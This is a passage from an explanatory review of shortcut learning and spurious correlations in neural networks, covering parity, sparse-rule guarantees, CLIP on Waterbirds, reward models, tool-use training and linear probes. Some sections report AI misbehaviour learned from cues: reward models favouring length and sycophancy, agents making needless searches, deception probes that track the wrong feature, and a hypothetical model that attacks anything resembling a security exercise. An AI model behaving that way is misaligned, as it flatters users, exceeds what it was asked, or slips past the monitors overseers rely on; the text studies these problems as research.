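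They also tried training settings close to Elman's. Starting with the full language still worked better, with an error of 0.088 against 0.107. Both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they reached on a similar language with their own settings, so Elman's settings may explain much of his original failure.

Rohde and Plaut argue that these networks learn links between nearby words first and then build up to longer ones, without anyone arranging that order. If so, the tendency to learn simple features first, which makes image networks rely on the background, helps a network learn grammar. Learning the simple patterns in the language helps the network learn the complex ones, whereas learning to recognise a lake does not help an image network learn what a duck looks like.

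Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, extend the criticism to limited memory. Neither simplified sentences nor a restricted memory was necessary in their simulations, and both hindered learning as the language became more like English. This removes much of the support for the remedy of Clark's that comes closest to being automatic, but not for his more general point that the order and manner of training can matter as much as the network's design.

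### Regularities that appear only after recoding

Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, trace a network's need for this kind of help to the way a regularity appears in the data. Their example has six cases, each with two inputs and a target. The last column of the table contains the difference between the inputs, a feature that is not itself an input.

| First input | Second input | Target | Difference |
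|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first input is useless by itself, because the target is 1 in half of the cases for each of its values. The second input is slightly informative, because the target is 1 in two thirds of the cases where the input is 2 and in one third of those where the input is 1. After recoding, it is obvious that the target is 1 exactly when the difference is 1.

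Clark and Thornton call a regularity type-1 if it appears in the frequencies of the original inputs, and type-2 if it appears only after some recoding. They describe the second input's partial connection with the target as "spurious" type-1 regularity. A learner that counts frequencies in the original inputs will find this connection first, and could use it to answer four of the six cases correctly without finding the rule.

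Parity problems lack even this kind of shortcut. The target is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With three inputs, knowing any two does not help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Clark and Thornton trained networks of many designs on 12 of the 16 possible cases with four inputs. The networks usually fitted the training cases perfectly within 1,000 passes, but they never did much better than chance on the other four.

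On this account, the obstacle is the size of the search. A learner has a limited number of frequencies to check, but it can recode the inputs in as many ways as there are computer programs. Clark and Thornton expect such problems to be common, because any rule about how inputs relate to one another may not be detectable from the inputs taken separately. For example, a simple robot that should approach small objects and avoid large ones has to compare how wide an object looks with how close it is.

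Their solution is to learn in stages, so that each stage provides new inputs for the next. In their example, the data list the cards in two poker hands and which hand wins. Individual cards are poor predictors of the winner. But a learner that can only subtract numbers and test whether they are equal could build a detector for a straight, in which each card is one higher than the last, and another for two pairs. "A straight beats two pairs" becomes a type-1 regularity once the detectors' outputs are used as inputs.

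In the 1997 version of *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton present this reuse of earlier learning as a strategy that does not depend on the task. But something must first lead the learner to build the straight detector, such as an earlier task in which straights mattered or a teacher who knows poker.

### A simpler constraint

In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, Bullinaria replied that simple constraints on the weights are often enough. He drew weights at random for a small network until he had 20 sets that solved 15 of the 16 cases of four-input parity. This took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 networks got the remaining case wrong. Changing any one input reverses the parity, so the cases most similar to the remaining one all have the opposite target.

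Bullinaria then required each hidden unit to give all four inputs the same weight. He now needed only 16.3 million attempts to find 20 solutions, and all of them handled the missing case correctly. The reason is that such a network can respond only to how many inputs are 1. If the missing case has two 1s, for instance, the training data contain five other cases with two 1s and the same target. (The argument would not cover a missing case of all 0s or all 1s, since no other case has the same count.)

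The constraint does not refer to odd and even numbers. Bullinaria proposes that learners could start by assuming as much symmetry as possible and relax the assumption wherever the data contradict it. He also suggests favouring nearby over distant information, which is how he interprets Elman's schedules. He adds that if constraints like these count as recodings, the distinction between type-1 and type-2 problems becomes less clear.

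Weijters and colleagues provide further evidence that stages are not needed. They trained their clustering method on 1,000 of the 4,096 cases of parity with 12 inputs. In nine of ten runs, it misclassified only about 1 per cent of new cases, while the tenth run stayed at chance. One trained network that they examined had negative weights on six inputs and positive weights on the other six. Its hidden units in effect subtracted the number of 1s in one half of the inputs from the number in the other half. Nobody had suggested this recoding, which is useful because the difference is even exactly when the total is even.

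These results show that help can uncover hidden structure without being task-specific. But symmetry is still not a neutral assumption. In the toy version of Waterbirds, where every training bird has either webbed feet and a water background or neither, a symmetric network would give the feet and the background equal weight. The training data would never contradict this weighting, so they would provide no reason to relax the assumption.

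### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues, who compared an image classifier with Goodman's "grue", offer a general preference with a mathematical guarantee. They prefer sparse rules, meaning rules that depend on few features. Suppose that each input has n features and that the true rule f uses at most k of them. The learner picks any rule h that also uses at most k features and agrees with f on every training example. The number of examples it needs is

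constant × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε))

The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the permitted rules are once the k features are fixed. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h will be wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs. This holds for any new distribution in which the features used by f or h are distributed as they were in training, however the other features change.

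The term k log n accounts for not knowing which k of the n candidate features matter, and it grows slowly with n. For a rule with five features, going from 1,000 candidate features to a million only doubles it.

Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the training setting and the new one, h and f disagree equally often in both. A theorem from the 1980s limits how often they disagree on the training distribution, so the same limit applies to the new distribution.

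The learner's chosen rule can fail even if the features of the true rule keep their distribution. In the red-pixel example, the XOR rule fails once the pixel is yellow, even if cats and dogs are distributed as before. The learner need not know which features f uses, but the guarantee for its chosen rule depends on those features.

This condition also explains why the theorem gives little protection against an ordinary shortcut. In the stars and moons example, f uses the shape and h could use the position, and both rules are sparse. The new images break the link between shape and position, so the joint distribution of the two features changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

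A weaker version of the theorem allows the distributions to differ. Suppose every event with a probability of at least ε in the new setting was at least r times as probable in training. The learner then needs at least 1/r times as many examples. In Waterbirds, bird type and background can be treated as two features. If all four groups are equally common in the new setting, waterbirds on land go from 1.2 per cent of the images in training to 25 per cent, so r is about 0.05 and the learner needs more than 20 times as much data. If the training set contained no waterbirds on land, r would be zero and no amount of data would be enough.

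### Where the features come from

The theorem applies to a fixed set of features, and those features determine which rules count as sparse, as with grue. In Clark and Thornton's six cases, the correct rule uses two features before recoding and one afterwards. When the features are the pixels of a photograph, no rule that recognises birds uses only a few of them.

Aaronson and colleagues partly remove this dependence with a version of the guarantee for subspaces. The true rule may depend on k weighted sums of the inputs, with unknown weights, instead of on k of the inputs. The two distributions have to match on all the weighted sums that f or h uses. The guarantee no longer depends on which coordinates describe the data, so it would still hold if someone rotated them.

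This freedom means the learner needs more examples. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, for a rule that compares one unknown weighted sum with a threshold, but with log n for a rule that uses one unknown feature. With 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, the first rule needs 1,000 examples and the second about 7. The difference is a rough measure of how many examples a good set of basic features saves.

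The preference can also favour the wrong rule. The average blueness of a photograph is a single weighted sum of its pixels, whereas detecting the shape of a bird almost certainly takes many. A learner designed to use as few sums as possible might therefore rely on the blue of the lake instead of the bird's shape.

Sparsity did help in a test with census data, where the features have clear meanings. Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2024 data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on data from Texas. They varied the strength of a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two classes.

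| Average number of columns used, out of 711 | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A classifier with 102 columns and one with 702 score nearly the same in California, but the second scores almost ten points lower in Texas. The denser classifiers used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues present this only as an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and the theorem concerns their joint distribution. The columns also came from a census questionnaire, so people had already chosen meaningful features.

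The theorem covers any sparse rule that fits the data, but it does not provide a way to find one. It also does not account for why large neural networks generalise, because they are usually so flexible that bounds of this type would require far more data than anyone has.

### Learning several rules

A designer who doubts that one preference can suit every task could have the learner produce several rules, then choose among them. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of similar models with a penalty that pushed them to fit the same data in different ways. Choosing among the models still requires outside information, but the designer doesn't need it until they have been trained.

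*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) develops the idea with collages. Each image has four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a car or truck, a pullover or coat, and a 0 or 1 from a house number. In training, all four tiles match the label, so a model could use any of them. An ordinarily trained network used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It was about 99 per cent accurate on a test in which only that tile matched the label, and about 50 per cent accurate on the tests for the other three tiles. Its rule was already very sparse, so a preference for few features would not have corrected it.

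To obtain different rules, the method trains many models together and adds a penalty for each pair:

penalty = cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂)

Here ∇f is again the list of the output's sensitivities to each input, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Suppose the inputs are feet and background. If both models use only the background, both lists are (0, 1) and the penalty is 1. If one model switches to the feet, its list becomes (1, 0) and the penalty falls to 0. A model that used both inputs equally would have a penalty of 0.5 when paired with either the feet-only or the background-only model.

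With real images, models could avoid the penalty by differing only in how they respond to changes that never occur in photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel. These differences would be useless, because the models would still give the same answer as one another for every natural image. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to estimate how natural images vary, and add a penalty for sensitivity to any other kind of change.

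The method found predictive features that ordinary training had ignored. Teney and colleagues then combined the best models into one that did better on data from other distributions. For the collages, they report the score of the best model on each test, as if someone had chosen perfectly. These scores show whether the candidates include a suitable rule, but producing such a rule is easier than identifying it. To identify it, they say, a designer needs something like validation data from another distribution or expert knowledge.

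### Disagreement and a few labels

In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues compare models' answers instead of their gradients. They train the models to agree on the training data and disagree on data from another distribution. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) learns several rules with the help of unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used, then chooses one using a few labels from that setting. The paper reports much better results than earlier methods when the training data do little to determine which rule is right.

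The toy Waterbirds data show how the choice could work if the unlabelled images contain the two combinations missing from training. A rule based on the feet and a rule based on the background agree on every training image but disagree on every unlabelled one. If a person labels a single web-footed bird on land as a waterbird, only the rule based on the feet fits all the labels.

This label requires less knowledge than a group label. The person has to recognise a waterbird but does not have to notice the background. If the learner has more candidate rules, the number of labels need not rise much. In the ideal case, where each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, five labels are enough to choose among 32.

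A learner can find two rules that disagree without either being the right one. Of the other two rules that fit the toy training data, one requires both webbed feet and water, and the other accepts either one. These rules also disagree on both missing combinations, but neither is the intended rule, so no label can lead a learner that has found only these two to the right one. Which pair it finds depends on its other biases.

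In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined this family of methods and similarly concluded that diversity alone is not enough for good performance on other distributions. Increasing the number of rules did not fix the problem in practice. They also found that the methods are very sensitive to the unlabelled data. Each works best with a particular kind of mixture and can do much worse with others.

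Waterbirds illustrates one likely reason. If most of the unlabelled images show birds on their usual backgrounds, the intended rule and the background rule should agree on those images. A method that requires models to disagree on them pushes at least one model towards wrong answers. Avoiding this requires collecting images for which the candidate features predict different labels, which is hard to do deliberately without some idea of what the features are.

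### What a person still supplies

None of these approaches works without outside information, but they require very different kinds of it.

| Approach | What a person supplies | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for each step | The steps of the solution | Nobody knows the steps |
| Graded examples | A ranking by complexity | The early examples fit a wrong rule |
| Growing memory | A schedule | Short fragments do not contain the basic rules |
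| Symmetric weights | The assumption that inputs play similar roles | One input matters and a correlated one does not |
| Sparse rules | A set of basic features | An unwanted rule is equally sparse |
| Several rules | Varied unlabelled data and a few labels | The intended rule is not among the candidates |

Norris needed the most specific knowledge and could not have reused it for another task. A designer can apply a growing memory, symmetry or sparsity to many tasks without analysing each one. But someone must then judge whether the chosen approach suits the task, and often cannot detect a mistake from the training data. Teney and colleagues point out that relying on shape over colour and texture makes sense for birds, while the opposite can make sense for traffic signs.

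Of the approaches in the table, only learning several rules postpones this judgement until there is something concrete to judge. A person who could not have listed the features of a waterbird in advance can still say whether a photograph contains one. Learning several rules is therefore the most promising of these approaches for shortcuts that nobody suspects, provided that the learner produces the intended rule and someone has photographs on which the rules disagree.

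## Pretrained and language models

People who label a photograph of a duck in a forest have seen ducks in other places, and a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and text has been trained on such examples too. It may therefore already have information about which features are relevant that a network trained only on Waterbirds lacks.

Pretraining could help in two ways. First, it can combine varied sources of data, which weakens correlations that are strong in only some of them. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of one source's photographs and in 55 per cent of another's. If the second source is nine times as large, the background matches in only 59 per cent of the combined collection. Pooling does not weaken a correlation that nearly every source shares, however. For example, most photographs of polar bears show snow or ice, whichever source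 they come from. Second, designers can tell a model that follows instructions to judge the bird and ignore the background.

### Animals in unusual places

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions and can classify a new image by comparing it with a short description of each class. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of a ready-made CLIP model on Waterbirds.

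| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, yet its lowest accuracy there is about the same as Izmailov and colleagues measured for a network trained on the dataset in the standard way. Factors other than the amount of training data also matter. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and a modified version trained on 12 million was less sensitive to the background.

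Researchers disagree about how CLIP compares with older networks. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that existing tests target the shortcuts learned by networks trained on ImageNet, so they may overstate CLIP's robustness. They built a test, CounterAnimal, from photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with each kind shown in a common setting and an uncommon one. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs, gives the example of polar bears on grass. CLIP models with different designs and training data did worse in the uncommon settings, while the settings had little effect on ImageNet networks. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), offers a theoretical reason. If captions correlate strongly enough with parts of the background, a model that learns to match images with captions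 also learns to match backgrounds with captions.

CounterAnimal, however, is slanted the opposite way. For each animal, Wang and colleagues chose two backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy fell sharply, so the test was almost bound to show a drop for CLIP. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises this way of dividing the images, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the accuracy gaps of some CLIP models. Photographs taken in unusual places may also differ in other ways, such as the animal's size or pose. The results show that models pretrained on web data still rely somewhat on backgrounds, but they are weak evidence that CLIP does so more than networks trained on ImageNet.

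Larger models and better training data reduced the problem in Wang and colleagues' tests. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger versions of CLIP were more robust, and that CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did. CLIP did much worse with written text in images and with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

### Which cues newer models follow

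Newer models answer questions about an image in words, and they can make mistakes by relying on what is usually true instead of what the image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which five then-leading models counted the legs of animals pictured with an extra leg. The models were right in 2.12 per cent of cases, apparently because they relied on how many legs birds and mammals normally have. Better models have since replaced these five.

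Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested 40 open models by asking whether a picture contained a particular object. They measure a model's reliance on a cue by editing pictures:

reliance = error rate when the cue suggests the wrong answer − error rate under a matched control

To test reliance on the scene, they erase an object but leave the things that usually appear with it. As the control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent. To test reliance on text, they paste in a sentence denying that a visible object is there. They then predict how often the model will be wrong in a new setting:

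predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 5 per cent and a reliance of 0.4, while another has an ordinary error of 10 per cent and a reliance of 0.1. The first is the better choice only if the cue misleads on fewer than a sixth of the questions.

Ordinary scores can therefore lead to choosing the wrong model. Among 18 of the models, the ranking by errors about random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by errors about absent objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15). A model's reliance on text also poorly predicted its reliance on the scene. But reliance on a pasted word did predict which models would misidentify real objects carrying a sticker with the wrong name, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for nine models that were not used to design the score.

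Choosing a model by predicted error instead of ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error rate from 30.4 to 18.8 per cent on new images from two collections, in which most questions were misleading. It did not help on a third collection, although Mohammad and Younis had preregistered a prediction that it would. The method does not require running any candidate model in the new setting, but someone has to name the cues, or supply annotations from which software can find them, and label 650 to 1,200 items to calibrate the software that detects the cues. The models were open ones, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

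### Instructions as a specification

When a model follows instructions, the wording of the request becomes part of the specification. A designer can write "classify the bird, whatever is behind it" instead of collecting photographs of waterbirds in forests. In its tests, *From What to How* found that even CLIP, which only compares images with text, became more robust when given fuller descriptions of the classes.

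A request can still leave something unspecified, and a model may then fill the gap with a correlation. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, gave language models sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and measured the probabilities of male and female pronouns. The sentences don't indicate gender, and every year and country has had teenagers of both sexes, but the probabilities changed with the year and the place. McMilin attributes this to selection, because gender affected who wrote or appeared in the training texts more in some times and places than in others.

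The models ranged from BERT to GPT-3.5, so the figures are out of date. A thousandfold range in model size made little difference to the effect, while training on instructions and human feedback made the most. A more exact request would resolve the ambiguity, for example by asking for "they" when the gender is unknown, but someone must first notice that the original request did not determine the pronoun. McMilin also built an automatic check for whether a sentence determines the pronoun, which was about 84 per cent accurate.

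The prompt can contain a misleading cue. In an example from Mohammad and Younis, a false hint in the prompt changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer but not Qwen2.5-VL-3B's. False text inside the image changed only Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer.

### New shortcuts from further training

A pretrained model can still learn spurious correlations from the data it is later trained on. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot controllers built on pretrained vision-language models. The demonstrations of different tasks often differ slightly in camera position or background, so a controller can learn to recognise the task from those details without using the instruction it is given. It then succeeds in familiar scenes, but in new ones it follows the visual details instead of the instruction.

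*Spurious Tool Use* measures a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Only correct final answers earned a reward. In each run, every factual question carried the same irrelevant cue. The table gives results, in per cent, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that do not require a web search.

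| Cue | Searches without cue | Searches with cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label imitating a web index | 0.9 | 40.1 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Tag reading "reference" | 1.2 | 21.3 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Instruction on answer format | 0.0 | 9.5 | 93.4 | 81.6 |

The web-index label raised the rate of needless searches by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed most of the problem.

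The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When 80 per cent of the training questions with the format instruction were factual, the instruction still raised searches on GSM8K by 8.4 points. At 70 per cent it had no effect. The strength was varied only for this cue, so the threshold may be different for others.

Placing cues that suggested programming on the mathematics questions did not lead to needless programming on factual ones. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to use the search engine well but not the programming tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50. If this explanation is right, agents could become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using tools. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two tools and one training run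 per condition. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the researchers put programming cues on the factual questions.

To correct the problem, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each tool call and subtract 0.5 from the reward if the call was unnecessary. Unnecessary searches almost disappeared, and accuracy did not fall. The judging was automatic, but people had first identified tool choice as something to supervise and defined "necessary".

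### Reward models that prefer long answers

In the tool experiments, the reward for a correct answer was sound but incomplete. In other cases the reward comes from a model with shortcuts of its own. Developers of chatbots often collect pairs of answers, ask people which one is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

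Developers train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences between answers. If people mostly preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it contained more information, the reward model can learn to score length, and the chatbot then learns to be wordy. The reward model can also learn to favor an agreeable tone or sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whatever they say.

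Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat all of these as shortcuts and try to remove several at once. Their method, PRISM, measures a list of features in every answer. It computes length and variety of vocabulary directly, and has GPT-4o rate others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. Part of the training objective then penalises

sum over the features of (correlation between reward and feature)²

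An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and to some extent with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, PRISM averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy, against 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. It also had the highest average of the 13 models compared on RM-Bench, where the answers differ subtly in content and style. But on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons its accuracy was only 46.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that it still relied on some misleading cues.

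Someone still has to list these features, even if they don't need to be labeled by hand. The list is debatable, since PRISM's measured features include helpfulness, which most designers would want the reward to follow.

### Confident false statements

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, show that a correlation can make a language model's false statements harder to detect. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. They set each attribute by the person's surname with probability ρ and otherwise drew it at random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half the people, then asked the models about the other half, whose details were not in the training data.

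Many methods for detecting false statements look for low confidence. They can work when ρ is zero, because the models then have no basis for guessing about people they have never encountered. When ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90 per cent of the time, so a well-calibrated model should be about 90 per cent confident about such people. In the experiments, detection became much less accurate as ρ rose, even for methods that examined the models' internal activations.

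Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models did this less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. Increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help, but these models are all tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about scale in general.

In this experiment, the surname is good evidence for a guess but a bad basis for a statement of fact, so whether it counts as spurious depends on whether the designers want guesses or statements of fact.

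For real models, ρ is unknown, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a substitute when they put factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models. They divided the number of articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. Where this overlap was greater, the models were more confident and consistent, even when they were wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because overlap may also reflect how familiar or difficult a question is.

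### Probes and the strength of features

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's internal activations. Safety researchers hope to use probes to detect deception or sycophancy that a model's outputs do not reveal. But a probe learns from labelled examples like any other classifier. If every sycophantic reply in its training data goes to a user who wants reassurance, the probe may learn to detect those users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. Similarly, a deception probe may learn to detect the style of the procedure that produced its deceptive examples.

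Researchers have measured which feature wins in such cases, using 37 features of text. For one pair of features, they trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose and tested them on Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers went by the language. The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs and then gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, chosen so that

preference for feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

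The preference for feature A over feature B is the average log-odds with which a classifier follows A when the two conflict. Each feature has a rating that works like a chess rating, which can predict the result of a game between players who have never met. For pairs left out of the calculation, the ratings predicted the preferred feature 96.5 per cent of the time for probes and 92.4 per cent for models fine-tuned as classifiers. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

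A short calculation shows why a simple probe behaves this way. Let a be the average change in the activations when the first feature is present rather than absent, and b the same for the second. In the training data the two always change together, so a probe that compares the averages of the two classes measures activations along a + b. A text with the first feature but not the second lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint, and its score is

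(a − b)/2 · (a + b) = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. Suppose the training data contain only emotional lies and unemotional truths, and that emotional tone shifts the activations by 3 units and lying shifts them by 1. An emotional but truthful text then scores (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the probe classifies it as a lie.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it. (Inoculation prompting instead names the unwanted feature.) The instruction hardly affected the probes, because it changed the model's answer but had little effect on how its activations represented the passage. Adding examples of one of the two missing combinations was enough to get the other right for 69 per cent of the pairs, though this often failed when the intended feature was one such as lying.

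Most of these experiments used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. In a model with 27 billion, fine-tuning strengthened the safety-related features, most clearly the harmfulness feature. The findings are also preliminary, since AI agents wrote much of the code and the researchers did not review it in detail.

### Adjusting pretrained features without group labels

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, try to remove the advantage of features that vary a lot. Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on the squares of their weights, which favors these features because they need smaller weights. Suppose a core feature takes the values 1 and −1 and a spurious one takes 5 and −5. To produce scores of 1 and −1, the probe needs a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.2 on the spurious one. The squares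 are 1 and 0.04, so the penalty for using the spurious feature is a twenty-fifth as large.

Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, which removes the advantage of high-variance features. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on a ResNet-50 by 13.5 points, without group labels or any information about backgrounds. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that the high-variance features are the spurious ones, which may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI. They did not test it on probes for deception or sycophancy.

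Whitening also depends on exceptions to the correlation. With the settings of one of their simulations, where the spurious feature matches the label 90 per cent of the time, their formula for the whitened classifier gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one. As the match approaches 100 per cent, the two influences become equal. If every lie in the training data is emotional, whitening cannot make the probe favor the feature its designers intended.

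Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use a trained network's mistakes to decide which of its features need more weight. Their method, MARLA, has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on 80 per cent of the training data, usually starting from a pretrained one.
2. Give each of the remaining examples the weight e^(γu), where u is the total probability the network gives to wrong answers and γ is a tuned constant.
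3. Find the few directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's outputs that uses only those directions.

If γ is 4, an example with u = 0.9 counts 30 times as much as one with u = 0.05. The limit on directions (the "rank constraint") keeps the correction from changing parts of the classifier unrelated to these mistakes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when no group labels were available, even for choosing settings. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

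| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 41.7 |
| Correction using all directions | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 75.3 |

The gain on MultiNLI was much smaller, from 66.4 to 69.7 per cent. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested MARLA when designers know about only some groups. On online comments, with one identity group known at a time, its worst-group accuracy was between 65 and 67 per cent, compared with 48 for ordinary training. Like JTT, MARLA treats low confidence in the right answer as a sign of a neglected group, so it can misidentify those groups when labels are wrong. Like last-layer retraining, it cannot add a feature that the network does not compute.

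### From shortcuts to goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent but pursues something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. Suppose designers train a model to break into computer systems when told to, and the instruction appears only in security exercises. The training data would also fit the rule of attacking whatever looks like an exercise, so the model might learn to do that whether or not anyone has asked it to.

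Some of the experiments on feature strength support this connection between classification and behaviour. The researchers trained a model to respond differently to two kinds of text, for example by writing cheerfully after one and gloomily after the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the model's behaviour always depended on the same feature that the classifier had used. The robot controllers and the tool-using agents also acted on cues that had merely accompanied the right action.

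These results make goal misgeneralisation more plausible, but they do not show how common it is. In the language-model experiments, the researchers planted the correlations, and the behaviours were simple. Searching the web whenever a label appears is also much narrower than a goal, which would guide many different actions in situations unlike those in training.

### Tests with shortcuts of their own

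Larger models and better data have reduced reliance on some spurious features. When designers use a model without further training, a one-sentence instruction can sometimes replace many labelled examples. But further training can teach the model to ignore the instruction, and designers will discover this only if they test the model on cases where the spurious cue and the instruction lead to different answers. Someone has to build those cases and may make mistakes in doing so.

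*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether vision-language models decline questions that an image cannot answer. On one part of a benchmark, a probe trained on the question alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly (an AUC of 1), because the benchmark's creators had made questions unanswerable by removing answer options or using stock phrases. On part of another benchmark, a probe that used only the image was also perfect, because masking had left traces in the images.

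On the researchers' own test set, VAD-R, the AUC was 0.48 using only the question and 0.47 using only the image, about the same as guessing. These results rule out strong clues that such probes can find in the question or the image alone, but the probes would not detect a clue that appears only when the two are combined.
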